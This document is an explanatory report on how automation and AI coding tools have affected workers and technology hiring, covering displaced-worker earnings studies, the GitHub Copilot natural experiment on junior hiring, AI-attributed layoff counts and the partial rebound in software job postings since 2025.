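Automation also made workers more likely to leave their employer. BenefitsPRO's *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019), a trade-press article on the draft, reports that 8.5 per cent of established staff and 7.2 per cent of recent hires left over five years. These must be departures on top of normal turnover, since far more than one worker in twelve changes employer in five years. Some of the more skilled workers may have left for better jobs.

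Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that automating firms in the Netherlands grew faster than others in revenue and employment, although their hiring slowed markedly around the time they automated. A firm can therefore have more employees than before while some of its original employees are worse off.

Automation's effect on workers who stay with their employer seems to depend on the type of firm. In *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals*, Roesch (2024) used Dutch data and found that pay rose by 2 per cent for people who stayed at multinationals after a burst of automation, and by 5 to 8 per cent for managers and for staff with more education or a background in computing or science. At domestic firms, pay fell by 1.4 per cent for those who stayed, and lower-educated workers bore most of the loss.

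Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers, whereas Braxton and Taska found that rising computer requirements make layoffs much more costly. The two results are compatible if people usually learn a new system while they keep their jobs, and suffer only if they have to find a new job without having learned it. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't observe the learning directly, but Ivanov's results are consistent with it.

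### Occupations that shrink slowly

Many people in a declining occupation never go through a mass layoff, because their employer shrinks through attrition or they move to other work before the work runs out. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) measured what happened to workers in declining occupations in Sweden, whether or not they lost a job.

Edin and colleagues used old forecasts of employment in each occupation to find declines that people had not anticipated. They compared workers in those occupations with similar workers in other occupations, taking account of cognitive and other skills. Simply comparing declining and growing occupations would be misleading, because people who expect a decline can avoid the occupation or leave early, and those who remain may have had poorer prospects from the start.

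Occupational decline reduced workers' average total earnings between 1986 and 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 per cent. For someone who would have earned $100,000 a year, that is $2,000 to $5,000 annually, or $56,000 to $140,000 over the 28 years before discounting. The loss came partly from lower pay while in work, and partly from fewer years of employment and more time spent unemployed or retraining.

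The average earnings loss is small because the decline took decades and most workers used that time to limit their losses. The average also includes people who stayed in the same job until they retired. Workers who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more. Employers may have let them go first, or they may have had fewer skills that another occupation would pay for, but the earnings figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

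### Flash programmers after 2010

Flash was a popular set of tools for making website animations and applications. In 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced that the company would not support it, and its use collapsed over the following years. *The death of a technical skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) studied the effect on an online marketplace for freelancers.

In an earlier account of *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe reported that hours of Flash work fell sharply but hourly pay barely changed. Pay could have fallen if more programmers had competed for each remaining job, but the number of applicants per job didn't change noticeably either. Suppose there were 100 Flash jobs a week and 500 applicants before the announcement. If the number of jobs drops to 20 and 400 applicants turn to other work, there are still five applicants for each job, and employers have no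 more bargaining power than before.

According to a 2020 draft by Horton and Tambe, the programmers who left Flash fastest were younger, less specialised or already had another skill to fall back on, while newcomers avoided it. MIT IDE's *The case for technological reskilling* reports that people learned most of their new skills by taking on different work rather than by going back to college.

Horton and Tambe argue that programmers left Flash quickly because experience with it became much less valuable after the announcement. A project pays a fee and also gives practice in a technology, which may lead to better-paid projects later. With less of that future benefit, a Flash project at the old hourly rate was a worse deal than before. Employers who wanted to keep using Flash could not get cheap labour, because the programmers they needed wanted a premium to work with a declining technology.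 Older programmers minded less, since they had fewer working years left to use a new skill.

The decline of Flash was a mild case because websites still needed programmers, who could use much of what they already knew. Flash specialists also worked on short contracts, so they could change direction one project at a time. A machine that did the programming itself would have been a different kind of shock. Stable hourly pay for Flash jobs also doesn't show that every specialist kept the same income, since some may have had fewer paid hours.

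### Where call centre workers go

Call centres provide more recent evidence, some of it about AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce analytics firm Revelio Labs, found that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. In middle-income countries, call centre employment had grown in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing suggests that AI chatbots contributed, though call centre companies have also been cutting costs in other ways.

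Call centre workers can move into better jobs, but few do. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 per cent of those who left call centres for other work went into technical support, software, data or "customer success", which means helping business clients to use a product. Median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent for those moves. Half of the whole group went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who chose to leave, so they are better evidence of where call centre experience leads than of what workers have lost because of AI.

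Some economists expect AI to create call centre jobs as well. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making it easier to hire across borders by reducing language barriers. The magazine also cites research in which an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent, though that study measured trade rather than hiring. Even if Harrington is right, new jobs abroad do not help workers who have lost theirs at home.

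### Why some workers lose so much more than others

The estimates look further apart than they are, partly because they average over different people.

| | Who is in the average | Period | Average loss, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Long-serving workers who left shrinking firms | Fifth year | About 25% |
| Davis and von Wachter | Men who lost jobs in mass layoffs | 20 years | About 12% |
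| Bessen and colleagues | Everyone already at a firm when it automated | 5 years | About 2% |
| Edin and colleagues | Everyone in an occupation that declined | 28 years | At most 2–5% |

The two small losses are averages that include many people who kept their jobs. If the whole Dutch loss fell on the 8.5 per cent of established staff who left because of automation, each of them lost about a year's pay over five years. Davis and von Wachter estimate that workers laid off in good times lose 25 per cent of their pay at first and about 18 per cent in the third year, which also adds up to nearly a year's pay over five years. The Dutch calculation is crude because it combines two versions of the study and assumes that nobody who stayed lost anything, but it suggests that losing a job to automation may cost workers about as much as losing one for other reasons.

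A slow decline in jobs is easier on workers because fewer of them have to look for a new job at short notice. German factories that installed robots, for example, mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

In Davis and von Wachter's data, whether younger or older men lost more depends on how the loss is measured. Men who lost a job in their twenties lost the equivalent of 2.1 years of their old pay, compared with 1.8 years for men in their fifties. But pay normally rises quickly for younger men, so their loss was about 10 per cent of what they could have expected to earn over twenty years. Men in their fifties lost 24 per cent of their expected earnings over ten years and had little time to make it up. Jacobson and colleagues found similar losses at all ages, but nobody in their sample was near retirement. Older workers did worse in the Dutch study, and so did older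 telephone operators when their exchanges switched to dialling.

Workers lose much less pay when another employer can use their skills. In Pennsylvania, workers from primary metals, which includes steel, were still losing 40 per cent of their earlier pay in the fifth year, compared with 3.5 per cent for those from finance, insurance and property. Even factory workers who found another job in the same narrow industry lost about 17 per cent. Those who moved to a different kind of factory lost 19 per cent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 per cent. The people who left may have had the weakest prospects, so changing sector probably did not cause the whole difference.

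How much pay displaced workers lose depends on the state of both the national and local economy. Workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, in the depths of a recession, lost 34 per cent of their pay in the fifth year, against 19 per cent for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, Huckfeldt (2021) offers an explanation: employers in skilled occupations become choosier during recessions, so more workers have to settle for less skilled work.

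The national unemployment rate can be a poor guide to how well people with specialised skills recover from a layoff. Canadian technology workers who lost their jobs in 2001 fared much worse than those laid off in 1992, even though the rest of the economy was stronger in 2001, because their own industry had stopped hiring.

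## Why did technology hiring fall after 2022, and how much was due to AI?

Technology hiring began falling in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so AI did not start the slump. Companies had hired unusually fast in 2021, and US interest rates were beginning to rise. AI coding tools then reduced hiring further, mainly of junior programmers. Estimates suggest that one of these tools, GitHub Copilot, caused between a tenth and a half of the drop in technical hiring at large firms between 2022 and 2024. There is little evidence that firms laid off existing staff because of Copilot.

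### The boom and the decline

During the pandemic, borrowing was cheap and much of daily life moved online. Raymond and Dillon (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that large firms' monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent of their technical workforce during 2021. At those rates, a firm with 1,000 technical workers would have gone from hiring 25 a month to 30.

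Employment in computer systems design, the industry that recovered best after the dot-com bust, grew by 5.7 per cent in 2022 and then stalled. These figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics include the self-employed.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in computer systems design, thousands | 2,477 | 2,618 | 2,623 | 2,591 | 2,579 |

The industry's 1.7 per cent job loss between 2023 and 2025 is about as large as its loss in the 2008–09 recession. Yet Glassdoor's Daniel Zhao told Channel Dive that job opportunities in the technology sector were probably worse than in 2008. This is possible because firms can keep most of their staff and still hire very few people.

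The official "information" sector has shrunk much more, losing 342,000 jobs, or 11 per cent, between November 2022 and April 2026 (Department of Labor, 2026). By November 2026 it employed 2.74 million people, about as many as in 2015 and 109,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to the financial blog Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). The decline has slowed to 7,000 jobs over the last three months of that year.

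The US Information sector includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and leaves out computer systems design. Film, sound recording and telecommunications accounted for 9,000 of the 13,000 jobs the sector lost in April 2026. Even so, some websites treat it as the technology industry. Careeronaut's *The US Information sector has lost 342,000 jobs since November 2022*, for example, calls it the government's official measure of technology employment.

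### How layoff counts work

US-based technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts between January and November 2026, 16 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to the *Challenger Report* from Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). Over the same period, cuts across all industries fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510, partly because government cuts fell by 92 per cent. Technology companies accounted for about a quarter of the total. In November, they announced 6,949 cuts, 44 per cent fewer than in November 2025.

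Announced job cuts are plans that can take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. It may eliminate some of those jobs as workers retire, and it could change its plans.

Layoff trackers such as Layoffs.fyi compile technology layoffs worldwide from news reports and company statements. Careeronaut puts that site's total at more than 645,000 since 2022. The total counts a person twice if two companies lay them off, and it may miss unannounced layoffs at small companies.

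### AI as the stated reason

Challenger also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. The figures below come from Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

| Period | Announced US job cuts for which employers cited AI |
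|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 |

The monthly count changed thirtyfold between May and October, far more than AI's capabilities did. This suggests that the count depends on a few big announcements and on what companies choose to say in them.

Most of the job cuts attributed to AI in November were outside the technology industry. Even if every technology cut that month was due to AI, at least 14,000 of the 20,992 must have been in other industries. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

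Companies have reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because investors may prefer to hear that AI has made a company more efficient than that the company hired too many people or is losing customers. A company that fears bad publicity might avoid mentioning AI. Nobody checks the stated reason against what happened to the work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the job-market data firm Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

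A count of layoffs also misses hiring freezes and attrition. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg reports that their model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month due to AI in affected industries as of June 2026. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that most of AI's effect could come from jobs that companies never advertise.

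### Over-hiring and interest rates

If over-hiring caused the slump, the firms that had grown fastest should have cut back most, and that is roughly what happened. Firms that later bought Copilot increased hiring more in 2021 than other firms did, then cut it much more sharply throughout 2022, before Copilot's business version was on sale.

Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for the later decline. Once a company has worked off its extra staff, it should go back to replacing people who leave, but employment in the information sector has fallen well below its pre-pandemic level. The long decline of telephone companies accounts for some of that drop.

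The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent in 2023. Higher rates hurt technology companies in particular because investors value many of them for profits that are years away. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $91 today at an interest rate of 1 per cent, but only about $61 at 5 per cent. Projects that looked worthwhile in 2021 no longer did, and start-ups found it harder to raise money.

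Technical hiring began to fall in the same month that interest rates began to rise. Higher rates may have caused the fall, but the hiring boom was also due to end around then, so timing alone can't separate the two causes.

Firms that never bought Copilot also cut hiring, which is better evidence that something other than AI reduced it. Their average monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7 per cent in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. Some of their staff may have used ChatGPT or other tools, but this is unlikely to explain most of the drop, especially in 2022.

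### The tax treatment of software development

Until 2022, US tax law let companies deduct developers' pay in the year they paid it. Starting that year, a 2017 law required them to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen years for work done abroad.

Suppose a new software company has $1 million of revenue and spends all of it on American developers. It has made no profit, but the rule spreads the deduction over five years and treats the money as if the company had spent it halfway through the first. The company can therefore deduct only $100,000 that year, which is half of one-fifth of its spending. It has a taxable profit of $900,000 and owes $189,000 at the 21 per cent corporate rate, which it may not have the cash to pay.

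If the company spends the same amount every year, its deductions catch up.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

The rule mainly hurt young and fast-growing companies, and its effect on stable companies faded. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, but companies must still spread the deduction for work done abroad over fifteen years.

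The tax rule took effect just before hiring fell, so it may well have contributed. It does not explain why the information sector lost another 109,000 jobs in the year to November 2026, after Congress had reversed the domestic part of the rule. Companies may respond slowly to a tax change, and advertised software jobs have risen since 2025, but many other things changed at the same time. Raymond and Dillon name the rule as a possible cause and say their method can't measure how much it contributed.

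### Moving jobs abroad

Raymond and Dillon counted each firm's hires worldwide and found that the average number of technical hires per firm fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Offshoring alone cannot explain this fall, because hiring the same number of people in India instead would have reduced American hiring without changing the worldwide total.

This doesn't rule out offshoring. The data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles and cover North America and Europe best, so some hires in India may be missing. They also wouldn't include jobs that firms gave to outside contractors. And a firm can move some jobs abroad while hiring fewer people everywhere.

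AI could also have made offshoring more attractive, for instance by helping programmers abroad understand a company's existing code. Raymond and Dillon studied 4,509 firms with staff in India and found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring there, but their estimates were too imprecise to detect a moderate shift.

### Cutting payroll to pay for AI

A company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI does none of the work. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. Goldman Sachs forecasts that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital investment in 2026.

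Layoffs can pay for only a small part of that spending. Even if each of the 178,450 technology job cuts announced in 2026 saved $250,000 a year, a generous guess, the total would be about $45 billion a year. Still, executives who have to show investors that they are limiting spending may find it easier to cut payroll than data centres.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The distinction matters for a recovery because, when the spending slows, companies might reverse cuts they made to save money.

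### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

To isolate AI's effect, Raymond and Dillon studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about existing code. The 5,414 firms in their sample employed 38 per cent of American programmers, and the data covered January 2021 to June 2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though which result would have suited the company is unclear.

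After November 2022, technical hiring at firms that bought Copilot fell by 10.1 per cent relative to firms that didn't, while the buyers' technical headcount rose by 6.7 per cent. Both results mostly reflect the buyers' hiring spree in 2021, so neither is good evidence of whether AI destroys or creates jobs.

Raymond and Dillon needed something that led some firms to buy Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, so they used the dates when firms' contracts with GitHub came up for review. Every firm in the sample already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers all have to approve new software, and their approval is easiest to get when they meet to review an existing contract. GitHub had scheduled these reviews before it launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023, so a firm whose review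 happened to fall in February 2023 could more easily buy Copilot early than a similar firm whose review fell in November.

A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. They were also hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. If reviews affected hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole difference must come from the roughly one firm in five that bought it because of the review. The effect on those firms is

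effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on adoption = −0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41

These figures are in logarithms, so −0.41 corresponds to a fall of about 34 per cent in monthly hiring. The same calculation with quarterly data gives a fall of 29 per cent, which is the paper's main result.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the quarterly figure runs from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent. The 7.6 per cent figure is only just statistically significant.

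Raymond and Dillon also checked whether the reviews might have affected hiring in some other way. If firms reset their budgets at the same time as their contracts, hiring should have fallen after reviews in earlier years too, and it did not. However, this test covered only the first six months after each review, and most of the fall in 2023 and 2024 came after that point. More reassuringly, firms did not hire fewer accountants after a review, which they would have done in a general hiring freeze. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had signed the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

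#### Fewer hires without more departures

Job separations did not measurably increase after a review, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 per cent. Advertised technical jobs fell by 14 per cent but stayed open for as long as before, so firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than had more trouble finding them.

Headcount did not measurably change either, but the study could not have detected a fall as small as the drop in hiring would cause in a year. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6 per cent fewer means 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 per cent of the technical workforce. If the effect lasted, the gap would grow to about 3.5 per cent after two years.

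#### Junior programmers

Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each job was coding, based on descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. The share ranged from 47 per cent in software engineering to 5 per cent in design engineering. Hiring fell for junior jobs that involved a lot of coding.

| Firms that bought Copilot because of a review | Estimated change in quarterly hires |
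|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15%, could be chance |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24%, could be chance |

Junior hiring held up in technical jobs such as cybersecurity, whereas an ordinary slump would probably have reduced it in every technical role. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adopting it cuts this share to 52 per cent.

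The paper uses a simple equation to explain why junior and experienced staff could fare so differently:

people needed in a group = group's share of the work × total software work ÷ work done per person

Cheaper software could lead a firm to take on more projects, which is called the productivity effect. But junior and experienced staff share the same total amount of software work, so this effect can't explain why only junior hiring fell. Either Copilot saved more labour in junior jobs, or firms moved work from junior to experienced staff.

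Raymond and Dillon think AI may reduce hiring of junior programmers partly because they mostly do self-contained tasks that somebody else can specify and check. Experienced engineers also design software and take responsibility for whole systems, and they may now use Copilot for work they would once have given to a junior colleague. Experiments have found that AI helps beginners most, but an employer may still hire fewer of them if its experienced staff can do their tasks in minutes.

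Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. New hires were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a postgraduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring of experienced engineers from outside the firm fell by about 13 per cent.

#### How much of the fall Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, the average firm's technical hiring fell by 16.1 people a quarter, from 55.3 to 39.2. The share of this drop due to Copilot depends on which firms the estimates apply to.

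| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm responds as the average firm did to a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that bought it because of a review hired less | 3.0 | 19% |
| Every firm that bought it responds equally strongly | 8.1 | 51% |

The last row assumes that the keenest buyers, who bought the tool without waiting for a review, changed their hiring in the same way as the other buyers. They might instead have hired more because they found more uses for the tool, or cut hiring further, so the actual figure could be higher than 51 per cent.

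Raymond and Dillon conclude that wider conditions in technical occupations account for at least half of the fall. AI could still account for more than half, because the share they attribute to wider conditions includes any effect of AI tools other than Copilot. It also includes hiring that companies held back because they expected AI to improve, although the Copilot estimates probably include some of that too.

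The results come from large, established firms that were 47 years old on average. A start-up that can afford to build more software might hire more programmers. The study also can't show whether people these firms did not hire found similar jobs elsewhere, or whether firms with Copilot took business from rivals that then hired fewer people.

The biggest limitation is that the data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. The best AI models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the real GitHub software problems in one test in 2023, and nearly 80 per cent by early 2026. Newer tools can carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, which could extend the effect to experienced engineers. AI's share of the hiring slump may therefore have grown since 2024.

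### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), economists at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion about young people by a different method. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. They found in their August 2025 draft that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

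They compared jobs within the same firm, so a firm that cut all hiring because of interest rates would not distort the result. But if companies had over-hired programmers in particular, the estimate would include the later correction. Raymond and Dillon criticize exposure studies in general for this problem, which their own method avoids by comparing firms at the same point in the same slump.

The two studies still support each other. Raymond and Dillon's evidence makes it more likely that AI caused part of the decline among young workers, and the payroll records show that the decline was large enough to reduce employment, not just hiring.

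### Small effects in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish records of pay and working hours. An earlier version covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and accounting. Adopting chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time.

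This is good evidence that chatbots had not yet harmed most people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people looking for their first job. An average over 11 occupations could also hide a larger effect on programmers. The surveys were from 2023 and 2024, when people were using early versions of the tools.

### What American job advertisements show

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) covers 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, sampled from the 188 million that Lightcast had collected. Most researchers give each occupation a fixed AI exposure score, but Wang and colleagues used an AI model to score the tasks in each advertisement, so a job's score could change when employers changed the tasks they listed.

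The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52 per cent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed kinds of job, and 39.5 per cent came from changes to the tasks within the same kind of job. The rest came from the two changes happening together.

A hypothetical example shows what these percentages measure. Suppose half of all job advertisements are for programmers, with 60 per cent of their tasks exposed to AI, and half are for nurses, with 20 per cent exposed. The average exposure is 40 per cent. If programmers' share of advertisements drops to 40 per cent, the average falls to 36 per cent, even though the tasks in each job are the same. The average falls by the same amount if employers still want as many programmers but rewrite their jobs so that only 52 per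 cent of the tasks are exposed.

The 52 per cent is a share of the fall in average exposure, so it does not mean that AI caused 52 per cent of the fall in hiring. The study has no comparison group unaffected by AI. Exposure was highest in finance, professional services and information, and higher interest rates also hurt some of these sectors. The decline began before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that the technology slump caused part of it.

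The finding about rewritten jobs is more useful because occupation totals can't show it. Among junior jobs, employers changed both which jobs they advertised and what those jobs involved. Among senior jobs, 71 per cent of the change came from a shift in which jobs employers advertised. A graduate who finds a junior programming job may therefore be doing different work from someone hired in 2021.

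### Why the results differ

| | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Similar firms with earlier and later chances to buy Copilot | Less junior hiring, no measurable rise in departures |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Lower employment of young workers in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | Almost no effect on pay or hours |
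| Wang and colleagues | Advertisements at different dates | Fewer exposed jobs, and changed tasks within jobs |

Much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because their data cover different workers. If firms hire fewer beginners but keep their existing staff, much as German factories did when they adopted robots, a study of existing staff will find almost no effect.

A fall in entry-level hiring also reduces employment faster among young workers than across a whole firm. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 each year and all of them stay, so that it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it hires only 60 the next year, that age group shrinks by 10 per cent. If the firm employs 4,000 people of all ages, those 40 missing hires equal only 1 per cent of its workforce. A severe fall in graduate hiring could therefore be easy to overlook in the firm's total employment.

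## Has technology hiring recovered since 2025, and for whom?

Demand for software workers has recovered a little since 2025, mainly for experienced people. In June 2026 American employers were advertising almost 15 per cent more software jobs than in late February 2025, but over a quarter fewer than before the pandemic. The number of people in coding jobs is growing slowly, but fewer young developers are in work. Some companies have rehired after cuts they blamed on AI, but personnel records suggest that only about one in nineteen workers laid off for any reason goes back to the same employer.

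### A rebound from a low base

In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US software development postings on the site had risen almost 15 per cent since 24 February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7 per cent. Software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level on 1 February 2020, but postings for all jobs were about the same as on that date.

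The rebound in software job postings looks larger when measured from 24 February 2025, the day the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Code, because postings were falling quickly that month. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that can carry out a programming task in several steps with little help. *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, published by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows the index at 66.0 on 7 February. Measured from that day, the rise is only about 10 per cent.

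| Date | Software postings (February 2020 = 100) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | FRED |
| 24 February 2025 | about 63 | Implied by the 15 per cent rise |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 | FRED |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 | FRED |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| June 2026 | 72.5 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

Indeed revises its old figures, so small differences between rows mean little. Postings seem to have risen fastest over the winter and more slowly in the spring.

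In 2022 software job listings were more than double their early-2020 level, according to *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), an article in the programmers' newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. By June 2026 they had regained less than 7 per cent of what they had lost since that peak. The peak came during a hiring surge, so early 2020 is a fairer baseline. Listings had closed about a quarter of the gap to that level, and at the same pace they would close the rest in the spring of 2030.

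The rebound did not at first reach related occupations. In the year to October 2025, job postings fell 13 per cent in data and analytics and more than 9 per cent in IT systems, according to CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives.

Evidence for the second half of 2026 is patchier. A chart in the writer Dror Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, which runs to 14 August, still shows software far weaker than the whole market. *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026) reports that US openings of all kinds reached 7.7 million in October, the most in over two years, with more vacancies in finance, insurance, health care and social assistance. Banks and hospitals employ many developers, but the total doesn't show how many of the new vacancies were technical.

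### Senior jobs and AI jobs

Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a posting for a senior AI engineer counts in both.

The 71 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that senior jobs grew faster than junior ones. If a site with 1,000 software postings gains 140, of which 99 are senior, senior postings have grown faster only if they made up less than about 71 per cent of the original 1,000.

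| Senior postings at the start | Growth in senior postings | Growth in other postings |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 25% | 7% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 14% | 14% |

In the second row, the rebound is equally strong at all levels. Other evidence makes the first row more likely. In *The AI hiring paradox*, by the staffing company Robert Half, 35 per cent of American hiring managers said they were putting more emphasis on experienced people over entry-level ones. Raymond and Dillon also found that GitHub Copilot reduced junior hiring.

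Counting every posting that mentions AI gives a larger number of AI jobs. Burleigh (2026), in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing...*, reported that more than 47 per cent of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026. Some of those jobs involve building AI products, while others only require a developer to use a coding assistant. An employer can also add "AI" to an old job description without changing the work.

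Jobs without AI in the title made up 63 per cent of the increase, so the rebound isn't limited to AI specialists. Demand for people who build AI products depends on the current investment boom, but if cheaper programming is leading ordinary companies to order more software, their demand could outlast the boom.

Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, says AI software developers now earn a wage premium. Advertised pay for software jobs in general rose only about 2.1 per cent in the year to December 2025 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), so inflation probably cancelled out the rise. A shift towards senior jobs would raise average advertised pay even if no individual job paid more.

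### Did coding agents cause the rebound?

Software job postings began to recover around the time Claude Code appeared. Indeed Hiring Lab warns that correlation is not causation, but calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". It also found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but generally rebounded the most in the final year of that period. It suggests that AI may be shifting from destroying jobs to creating them.

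An ordinary recovery could produce the same pattern. In the example below, software and an invented occupation each regain 7 per cent of what they lost. The software figures are close to Indeed's.

| | Peak | Low point | After regaining 7% of the loss | Rise from the low point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 200 | 63 | 72.6 | 15% |
| An occupation with little AI exposure | 120 | 100 | 101.4 | 1.4% |

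Software has a much larger percentage rebound because it had fallen further, and the calculation doesn't include any effect of AI. The real occupations may not have followed this rule, but a link between AI exposure and the size of the rebound can't rule out that they did.

Several other things changed in 2025. Congress restored the immediate tax deduction for American developers' pay that July, firms that over-hired in 2021 had already had three years to shrink, and companies were spending heavily on AI. A new tool also takes time to affect hiring, since firms have to try it, decide what else they could build and find the budget. A turning point in the same month as the launch therefore looks more like chance.

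A better test would compare similar firms that got coding agents earlier and later for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, as Raymond and Dillon did for Copilot. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), summarises studies of AI adoption, but none of them makes this comparison. One, by the expenses company Ramp, found that employment grew by 10 per cent in the two years after firms adopted business AI tools, mostly at the firms that spent the most on them per employee. But growing firms have more money to spend on new tools, and firms that bought Copilot had already been hiring faster than others.

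### Software hiring in other countries

Software's share of all job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026 in most of the large, rich economies that Indeed Hiring Lab examined. Germany and France were the exceptions, and in Germany the share was still falling in mid-2026. The rise was most consistent in English-speaking countries.

Software's share of job postings can rise without any increase in software postings if other postings fall. The American figures imply that software's share grew by nearly a quarter, but about a third of that growth came from the fall in other postings. If software postings had stayed flat, their share would still have risen by 7.5 per cent. In Germany and France, a flat or falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer software vacancies, because other postings may have grown.

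Indeed's economists suggest that English-speaking countries adopted coding agents earlier. Many of those countries also have large technology and AI industries, so they would have gained more from the investment boom even without coding agents. A comparison of half a dozen countries can't separate these two explanations. Germany does show that the arrival of coding agents is not enough to make software vacancies grow faster than vacancies in the rest of the market.

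### Have jobs followed the postings?

The number of people in coding-heavy occupations was still growing in early 2026, though more slowly than before, according to Federal Reserve research cited by SIEPR. So the long fall in postings meant that employers had mostly stopped expanding, not that the total number of coders was shrinking.

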